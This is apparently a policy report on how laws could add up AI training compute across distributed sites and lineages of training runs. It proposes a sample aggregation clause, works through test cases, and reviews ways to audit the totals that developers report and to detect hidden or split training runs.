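Suppose a regulator wanted a training run of 10^26 operations to take at least two years on any unreported cluster. If the cluster ran at 40% of its maximum speed, that maximum could be no more than about 4×10^18 operations per second, or 4,000 H100s. This assumes that the developer uses only one such cluster.

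The draft also bans countries from splitting up chips to get below the limit, which the EU ETS does not do. This ban depends on the country's purpose, so a country that moved half of a cluster to another city could say that it did so because electricity was cheaper there. The condition about working on the same tasks is more useful in such a case, because it applies whatever the reason for the move.

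### Why training no longer needs one site

Chips used for training have traditionally been close together because they constantly exchange results. In the most common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. The groups calculate how the parameters should change, combine their results and start the next step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to update each other several times a second. If the connection is slow, most of the chips spend their time waiting.

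Electricity is one reason to spread AI chips across sites, and *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. One solution is to build faster connections between sites. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B model on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 km apart, and kept more than 96% of the speed it had achieved in one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google have also trained frontier models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, in several data centres, although the distances between them are not public.

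*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The run would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. Exchanging results between sites would lengthen it by at most 5%, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses, which are simpler to operate, and to divide training among distant sites only when they cannot get enough power in one place.

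Even the smallest of the 23 sites, at 300 MW, would perform about 6×10^20 operations per second, six times the order's threshold. Officials would therefore know about every site, but they would still have to find out that all the sites were training the same model.

### Methods that communicate less often

Developers can also reduce how often the sites exchange results. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

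1. Every cluster starts with the same parameters.
2. Each trains its own copy on different data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The clusters average these changes, use the average to update the shared model, and start the next round from the result.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and four clusters move it to 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. The average change is −0.07, so simple averaging would give 0.93. DiLoCo instead uses −0.07 as the direction of the next update and combines it with changes from earlier rounds, which produces a better model. If each cluster takes 500 steps per round, the clusters exchange about 500 times less data than if they exchanged it after every step.

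Later versions relax the method's requirements further. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges different parts of the model at different times, which avoids peaks in traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, lets clusters finish a round at different times. A central program combines the results that are ready, and a cluster that has broken down can catch up later. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) does not require the copies to be identical at the end of a round, only close to one another.

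Google's main reason for the decoupled version was reliability. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with hardware failures, a single group of chips did useful work only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for 16 separate groups. A developer may therefore divide a run into loosely connected parts even if all the chips are on one campus and it has no legal reason to do so.

These methods make network speed a poor boundary. According to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*, training across eight data centres took 0.84 Gbit/s with Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gbit/s with the conventional method. The conventional method exceeds the order's limit of 100 Gbit/s, but Decoupled DiLoCo falls below even the treaty's limit of 25 Gbit/s. A limit low enough to cover Decoupled DiLoCo would be below the speed of some home internet connections.

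Google DeepMind (2026) presents the method as a way to train models in data centres around the world. If the data centres are in different countries, each national authority may see only the part of the run in its own country.

Communicating less often can make training less efficient. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that it makes the clusters' results combine less well. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. The Google team, by contrast, reports results comparable to standard training, but its experiments used only around a thousand real chips, so they do not show how large the loss would be in a much bigger run.

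If splitting a training run among clusters makes it less efficient, the model needs more total compute. A model that would take 8×10^25 operations on one cluster might need 1.2×10^26 on eight to perform as well, which would put it above California's threshold. Splitting the run therefore helps a developer stay below the threshold only if officials count each cluster separately.

### Training over the internet

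Each of the large developers' multi-site runs has one company in charge. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, and use "decentralised training" only for runs in which many people contribute chips without a central coordinator. A law can require the company in charge of a distributed run to report all its clusters, but a decentralised run may have nobody who can do so.

Several groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections. The compute figures below use the estimate of six operations per parameter per training token.

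| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 FLOP | 0.6% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 FLOP | 3% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 5% |

Covenant-72B was the largest such run when Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described it in *Covenant-72B* in March 2026. Participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and could join or leave without anyone's approval. A validating program scored their updates and selected which to include. The model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B. Meta had trained Llama 2 70B in a conventional cluster on almost twice as much data. The two models' training data also differed in other ways, so the comparison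 does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, but that their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. It did not expect them to catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

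Legal thresholds do not rise with the frontier, though. If training runs over the internet kept growing 20-fold a year from the level of Covenant-72B, they would pass 10^25 FLOP after about a year and 10^26 after a little less than two. Epoch AI is less certain how long this growth can last. Comparing these runs with earlier volunteer networks and Bitcoin, it estimates that they could grow to use 50 to 5,000 times more compute. Fifty times Covenant-72B would be about 2.4×10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

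Even Covenant-72B had some coordination from a company, Covenant AI, which helped to organise the run and publish the model. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training method was yet fully decentralised. An authority could therefore hold the organiser of such a run responsible for its total compute, much as the Commission usually treats the coordinator of a consortium as the provider. This would become harder if participants learned to organise a run entirely among themselves.

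### What could replace the site as the boundary

A legislator who stopped using co-location as the test would need another way to decide which clusters to add together. The main options differ in what officials must be able to observe.

| Boundary | What officials add up | What they need to see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model updates | Clusters that contribute to the same parameters | Training records from every cluster | The boundary may not exist until training starts |
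| Common control | Chips that a company and its affiliates own or rent | Ownership records and rental contracts | Includes chips used for other work and misses independent partners |
| A register of chips | Any group of registered chips | The location, holder and connections of each chip | Does not show what the chips are doing |

Shared model updates are the closest equivalent of a technical connection in the EU ETS. Clusters would count together if they helped to train the same model, however far apart they were and however rarely they communicated. A cable that only carried backup files would not be enough to link two clusters, just as an ordinary energy supply was not enough to link the two units in *Granarolo*.

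A rule that required the clusters to hold identical parameters might not cover methods such as Factored Gossip DiLoCo. If the rule counted only clusters that calculate updates, it would leave out much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where some chips produce attempts at a task and others use the best attempts to adjust the model. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run over the internet, the chips that produced attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, according to Epoch AI. The rule should therefore also count clusters that generate training data for the run.

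Some of the records needed to add up compute already exist. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each cluster sends the central program the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed, which the program uses to weight the results. An official could use the same numbers to estimate each cluster's share of the compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a cluster that processed 2.5 trillion tokens would have contributed about 1.5×10^24 FLOP.

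The developer has these records, but the owner of a data centre may not. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could split a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part. The volume and destination of the data leaving a cluster might show that the parts belong to the same run, but the companies would probably have to share information to recognise this.

Officials also cannot use shared updates to determine how large a cluster is before training starts. Four clusters might train one model this month and four different models the next, without any physical change. The test therefore suits a threshold on total compute better than one on speed, because a speed threshold needs a cluster boundary that stays the same.

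Common control is a more stable basis for adding up compute. If a company rented all four clusters in the example, officials would count them together, at a total of 10^20 operations per second, before it started training. They would have to check rental contracts as well as ownership because, as with a leased boiler, the company that uses the chips may not own them.

The drawback is that most large AI companies also use chips to answer customers' questions. A company with 10^20 operations per second spread over twenty sites might not train any large models. Including it would be reasonable if it only had to send the government a short report, but much less so if it had to apply for a licence. A rule based on control would also not add together the compute of four independent companies that train a model together, or of the participants in a run like Covenant-72B.

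A register of chips would let officials try several boundaries when adding up compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each country to list the location, type, number and connections of the chips in its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and to update the list at least every 90 days. Each country would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If the register included the companies that owned and rented the chips, officials could add them up by building, company or corporate group, and legislators could change the threshold without collecting the data again.

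The draft treats broken and retired chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. This rule is similar to the CJEU's test for capacity limits in *Apollo Tyres*.

The amount of work depends heavily on the size limit. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025 at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. That was enough for at most 155 clusters of 10^20 operations per second, but for more than 900,000 clusters just above the treaty's limit. The real number of small clusters would be far lower, since companies keep many chips in large data centres. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents to be fairly easy to find and sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

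Any size limit also leaves some chips out of the register, just as the 3 MW exclusion leaves small boilers out of the sum. Modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that clusters below registration limits could together exceed existing compute thresholds, at extra cost.

Some critics doubt that officials could track enough equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that regulating AI compute in general would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. The objection is strongest for runs on thousands of small machines and weaker for the largest developers, whose sites use hundreds of megawatts and are hard to hide.

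For those developers, a register can provide an upper limit on training compute. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform at most about 7.7×10^26 operations in 90 days, or 3.1×10^26 at 40% of maximum speed. If it reported a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, officials would need the training records to tell whether the remaining capacity had served customers, trained other models or been used for more training of the same model.

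## Drafting a compute aggregation rule and checking compliance

A legislator writing a rule to add up training compute must answer much the same questions as an emissions trading official at a boiler house: what to count together, what to leave out, who is responsible and what happens after a change. The clause below is an illustration written for this report, not the text of any law or proposal. It assumes that the law already has a compute threshold, as the AI Act and SB 53 do. Its percentages are starting points.

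### A sample clause

1. **Object.** The threshold applies to the total training compute of a model's lineage, which consists of all the runs and earlier models whose results feed into the model.
2. **What counts.** The total includes every operation that adjusts parameters in the lineage. It also includes every operation that generates training data for the lineage, including data that the developer later discards, unless anyone can obtain the data free of charge. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Evaluations do not count.
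3. **Connection.** A run belongs to the lineage if the model contains or continues from parameters that the run produced. Distance, contracts and changes of name make no difference. Each run counts once.
4. **Whose compute.** Operations count whoever performs them and whoever owns the chips. In paragraph 9, a company's own runs include those of its affiliates and contractors.
5. **Period.** Operations count however long ago they took place.
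6. **Small runs.** A company may leave out runs below 1% of the threshold if all such runs in the lineage add up to no more than 5% of the threshold. If the lineage exceeds the threshold without them, the company must add them back to the total it reports.
7. **Limits.** Before a run starts, the company must forecast the total as if the run will use all the chips and time reserved for it. It may use a lower figure only if the authority can verify a limit on the run and nobody can lift that limit without the authority's permission.
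8. **Changes.** Once a lineage exceeds a tenth of the threshold, the company that controls its parameters must keep records of every run. The company must notify the authority within two weeks if it expects the total to exceed the threshold, or if it transfers the parameters when the total is above half the threshold.
9. **Responsible company.** The company that directs the last run and controls the resulting parameters is responsible for the whole lineage. If it started from a model that an unaffiliated company had released to the public, it is responsible only if its own runs exceed 15% of the compute already in the lineage. A company that sells parameters must hand over the run records.
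10. **Artificial arrangements.** The authority may disregard an arrangement that has no economic reality and whose only aim is to keep a lineage below the threshold.

Most of these paragraphs have a counterpart in the emissions rules:

| Paragraph | What it copies from the EU ETS | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Object | The installation, Article 3(e) | A chain of runs replaces a place |
| 2. What counts | The sum of thermal inputs, Annex I, clause 3 | Counts work done, not capacity |
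| 3. Connection | The technical connection, Article 3(e) | Parameters replace pipes and belts |
| 4. Whose compute | Nothing | SB 53 has an affiliate test, but only for revenue |
| 5. Period | Nothing | A boiler's capacity does not accumulate |
| 6. Small runs | The 3 MW exclusion and clause 5 | Limits the combined size of the excluded runs |
| 7. Limits | The *Apollo Tyres* conditions | Applies to a forecast |
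| 8. Changes | The duty to report changes, Article 7 | Starts well below the threshold |
| 9. Responsible company | The operator, Articles 3(f) and 6 | Requires a seller to hand over records and exempts small modifications |
| 10. Artificial arrangements | The principle that the CJEU discussed in *Granarolo* | Puts the principle in the rule itself |

Paragraph 4 prevents a group from dividing its changes to another firm's model among five subsidiaries, each of which stays below 15%. It does not affect the lineage total.

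Paragraph 7 matters most for a company that plans to stop just short of the threshold. Suppose it reserves 5,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, for 60 days. The chips could perform 1.04×10^25 operations in that time, but the company says it will stop after 50 days, at 8.6×10^24. Under paragraph 7, it must forecast the higher figure unless, for example, its cloud provider will cut off the job after 50 days and cannot extend it without the authority's permission.

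Paragraph 8 requires record-keeping before a lineage reaches the threshold, so that the authority does not overlook its growth as it might overlook a factory that expands past 20 MW. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, record-keeping would begin at 10^24, an amount of computing that would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

### Six test cases

The table applies the clause to six cases, with the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

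| Case | Lineage total | Result | Too much or too little? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm trains a model in three stages of 4×10^24 | 1.2×10^25 | Covered | Neither |
| A firm merges three models that it trained separately with 4×10^24 each | 1.2×10^25 | Covered | Too much, if the merged model is little better than its parts |
| A firm trains a model with 7×10^24, and its subsidiary abroad adds 5×10^24 | 1.2×10^25 | Covered; the parent is responsible if it directs the subsidiary's run | Too little in practice, if the authority cannot obtain the subsidiary's records |
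| A start-up adds 2.5×10^24 to an unrelated firm's open-weight model (one that anyone can download), which took 8×10^24 | 1.05×10^25 | Covered; the start-up is responsible | Too much for a harmless adaptation; too little for a dangerous one that needs less compute |
| Five universities train one model, using 2.4×10^24 each | 1.2×10^25 | Covered; the coordinator is responsible | Too little, if the consortium dissolves after the release |
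| Two developers each train a model with 9.5×10^24 on the same purchased synthetic data, which took 10^24 to generate | 1.05×10^25 each | Both covered | Too much, if a developer uses only part of the data; too little, because the model that wrote the data does not count |

The best remedy for merged models is a right to contest the result, as in the AI Act. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) asks for actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence, and it can reverse its decision if the information is seriously incomplete or misleading. A state that added the clause to SB 53 would need to create a similar procedure.

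The subsidiary abroad mainly poses an enforcement problem. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, and a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that other company counts as the model's provider. A group could use this to make a small sales subsidiary responsible for a model the subsidiary knows little about. The sample clause avoids this by keeping responsibility with the company that directed the last run.

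The start-up may struggle to find out how much compute the original model took, because the AI Act exempts publishers of open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties. The start-up could estimate the figure from the number of parameters and training tokens, if the publisher has disclosed them. Otherwise, the law could use a fixed figure, as the Commission does in its one-third test. With a 15% limit, that figure would be 1.5×10^24 FLOP.

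Any percentage threshold will miss some important modifications. Pistillo and Villalobos, who proposed that fine-tuning should count from 15%, cite a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1–1% of the original compute. Independent firms could also modify a model in turn. If five firms each added 14% to the running total, an original 8×10^24 would grow to 1.5×10^25, and none of them would be responsible. Counting all additions since the original release would prevent this, but it would make the fifth firm responsible for compute the other four had used.

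The universities' run would cost about $17 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the clause would not burden a small research project. Their coordinator should have to name a successor to keep the records if the consortium dissolves.

The Commission's exclusion for public synthetic data might also cover data that anyone can buy. The sample clause is stricter because it excludes only free data. It also requires the vendor's cooperation, since the two developers cannot measure the vendor's computation. A vendor that sold the data in parts could tell each buyer how much computation went into the part that buyer bought.

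Another limit is that the clause counts inference only when it produces training data. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute thresholds, found that no existing regime attaches an obligation to inference.

### Checking a reported total

Officials currently depend on what developers tell them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the jurisdictions it examined has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total is correct or that the developer disclosed every relevant run. In the EU, a notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

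A reviewer can check a lineage total by starting with the finished model and working backwards:

1. Trace the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters. The log for each run should identify the checkpoint it started from and the one it produced. It should also give a hash of each, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The chain should lead back to random parameters. If it begins with parameters that someone has already trained, a run is missing.
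2. Calculate the compute of each run from the number of parameters and tokens in its log, and add up the results.
3. Compare the total with cloud invoices, or with usage records if the company owns its chips.
4. Ask affiliates to declare which runs they carried out and which checkpoints they sent or received. Each transfer should appear in the declarations of both companies.
5. Repeat a sample of the training steps and compare the results with the log.

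Invoices can overstate the compute that counts toward a model's total. Developers often save memory by calculating some intermediate results twice, and the Commission's guidelines leave out the repeated work. If a developer recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. An estimate based on chip use would then be 1.2×10^25 operations for a model whose correct total is 9×10^24. The reviewer should ask the developer to explain such a difference before treating it as evidence of a hidden run.

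Software can produce much of the log automatically. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs a training job and issues a signed record of the model and data, with hashes that an outsider can check. The prototype handles only simple tasks with tables and images, so nobody has shown that it works for a large language model. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards for AI documentation, distinguishes a record's integrity, which signatures can guarantee, from its truthfulness, which requires outside checks. A signature therefore can't prove that the log includes every run.

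Repeating part of the training is a stronger check. In Proof-of-Learning, the developer saves checkpoints and the data used between them, and a reviewer repeats the training between some of the checkpoints. However, *SciCheck* (2026) cites later research in which an adversary could forge a log that passed the check for less than the cost of honest training. A developer might use a forged log to make a model's training history look shorter than it was.

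*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested a similar approach for a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model. The contractor seals its records and the auditor checks a random sample. In one experiment, the auditor sampled 10 of 200 steps and looked for data that the contractor had not declared:

| Steps with undeclared data | Trials in which the auditor detected it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3–5% |
| 5 | 22% |
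| 10 | 40–42% |

The chance of detection is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, where *f* is the share of steps in the sample and *k* is the number of false steps. A contractor that falsified 100 of the 200 steps would almost certainly fail the audit. But this method is much less useful against threshold splitting, because an auditor can sample only logged steps. A developer that left out a whole run could pass if it also disguised where the next run started.

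Secure hardware could strengthen the link between a log and a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using a protected part of a chip to hash a model's parameters during training and again when the developer evaluates or deploys the model. The paper estimates that this would take one to four years to develop and leaves open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

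### Signs of splitting

An authority will not have time to repeat part of every training run, so it needs to choose which runs to check. The simplest sign that a run needs checking is a reported total just below the threshold. Because the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, any reported figure above about 7.7×10^24 could correspond to a true total above 10^25. It would make sense to ask for full records when the reported total falls between these two figures.

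Some other signs are:

- companies with the same owners or managers repeatedly hand over one lineage to each other;
- a run stops below the threshold, and another company soon continues it with the same data and settings;
- the buyer of a half-trained model is newly founded and has no engineers;
- a developer publishes a large synthetic dataset shortly before training on it, which removes the cost of generating the data from its total;
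- invoices show far more chip use than the developer can explain.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A developer may stop training at 9×10^24 FLOP because it ran out of money, and a research group may publish its data because it wants others to use it. The signs should therefore prompt a request for records, not an immediate penalty.

Employees may notice that a company is splitting its training runs before an official does. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), California's law prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against covered employees who report a violation to the state's Attorney General. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it exceeded the compute threshold or intended to, which may be the point in dispute. An employee who added up the runs incorrectly might not be protected. A law that includes the sample clause should extend this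 protection to employees of any company that has to keep run records.

### What a reviewer cannot see without access

A reviewer who works only from documents cannot tell whether they are complete. A company that owns its chips may have no invoices for their use, and it can delete the log and checkpoints of a run it wants to hide. A foreign affiliate may refuse to answer questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that organisations declare the large clusters they own and how they use them. A reviewer could then ask about any chip time that the declared uses do not explain, although a false declaration might account for all the chip time.

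*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to detect undeclared training from outside the computer. Kimpson recorded the electric current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew over 23.4 hours. A program learned the pattern of the declared work and raised an alarm when the current departed from it. It detected all 188 test episodes in which an operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, usually within a few seconds. However, the program could miss hidden training if the operator had also trained a model while the inspector was recording the declared work.

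The experiment used a small model on a single chip, so the result may not hold in a large data centre. The method also shows only that training took place. To calculate a lineage total, an official would still have to find out which model the chip was training and for how long.

Total power use is less informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that a power meter could miss hidden work equivalent to between 0.41 and 1.16 machines, even when the inspector knew which number format the declared work used. With more information about the declared work and narrower assumptions about the hidden work, the upper limit fell to about 0.06 machines. Power readings are therefore useful mainly as a check on other records.

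### Objections to adding up compute

The number of models covered by the law will rise with or without aggregation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Most of this growth comes from keeping the threshold fixed while developers use more compute, so if aggregation makes the law too burdensome by covering more models, raising the threshold is a better response than ignoring some of the runs.

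Record-keeping should be cheap compared with training, since developers already log their runs and save checkpoints. Storing enough checkpoints for a later audit costs more, but *ReplayAudit* estimates that keeping only a 5% sample would reduce the storage in its small test from 286 to 14 megabytes. Complying with the duties that apply above the threshold costs more still. A legislator can use a revenue test to limit that cost for small companies, as California does for its strictest duties.

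Developers may also object that run logs reveal trade secrets, such as a model's size and the amount of data. An authority can reduce this risk by collecting only totals and hashes at first and inspecting the full logs at the developer's office if it has doubts. In the EU, the Commission must protect confidential business information that it obtains during enforcement. California exempts safety incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and whistleblower reports from its public records law. Compute records are not on that list, so a state that adopted the clause should add them.

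Paragraph 9 requires a seller to give its run records to the buyer, which may be a competitor. The seller could instead send the detailed records to the authority and give the buyer only the total. For the longer term, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests technology that would let a developer prove compliance without revealing secrets such as its model's parameters.

The objection about open collaboration is harder to answer. If a company becomes responsible for compute that a stranger used years earlier, it may avoid building on open models. The 15% exemption protects most companies that make small changes. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that only large organisations could exceed 15%. They estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, so 15% would cost $15 million. Under the European threshold, 15% would cost only about $1.5 million, which many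 start-ups could afford. The EU might therefore prefer a higher percentage, although that would leave more models above the threshold with nobody responsible for them.

A legislator could also reduce the duties instead of the number of companies that have them. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that becomes a provider by significantly modifying a model has only limited duties, centred on documenting its changes. The Commission's guidelines do not extend this relief to the risk duties for models with systemic risk. But a legislator could reasonably give a start-up that takes an open model slightly over the threshold more time to comply, or let it reuse the original developer's safety tests where they still apply. Publishers of open models could help by releasing the compute total and the checkpoint hashes with the parameters.
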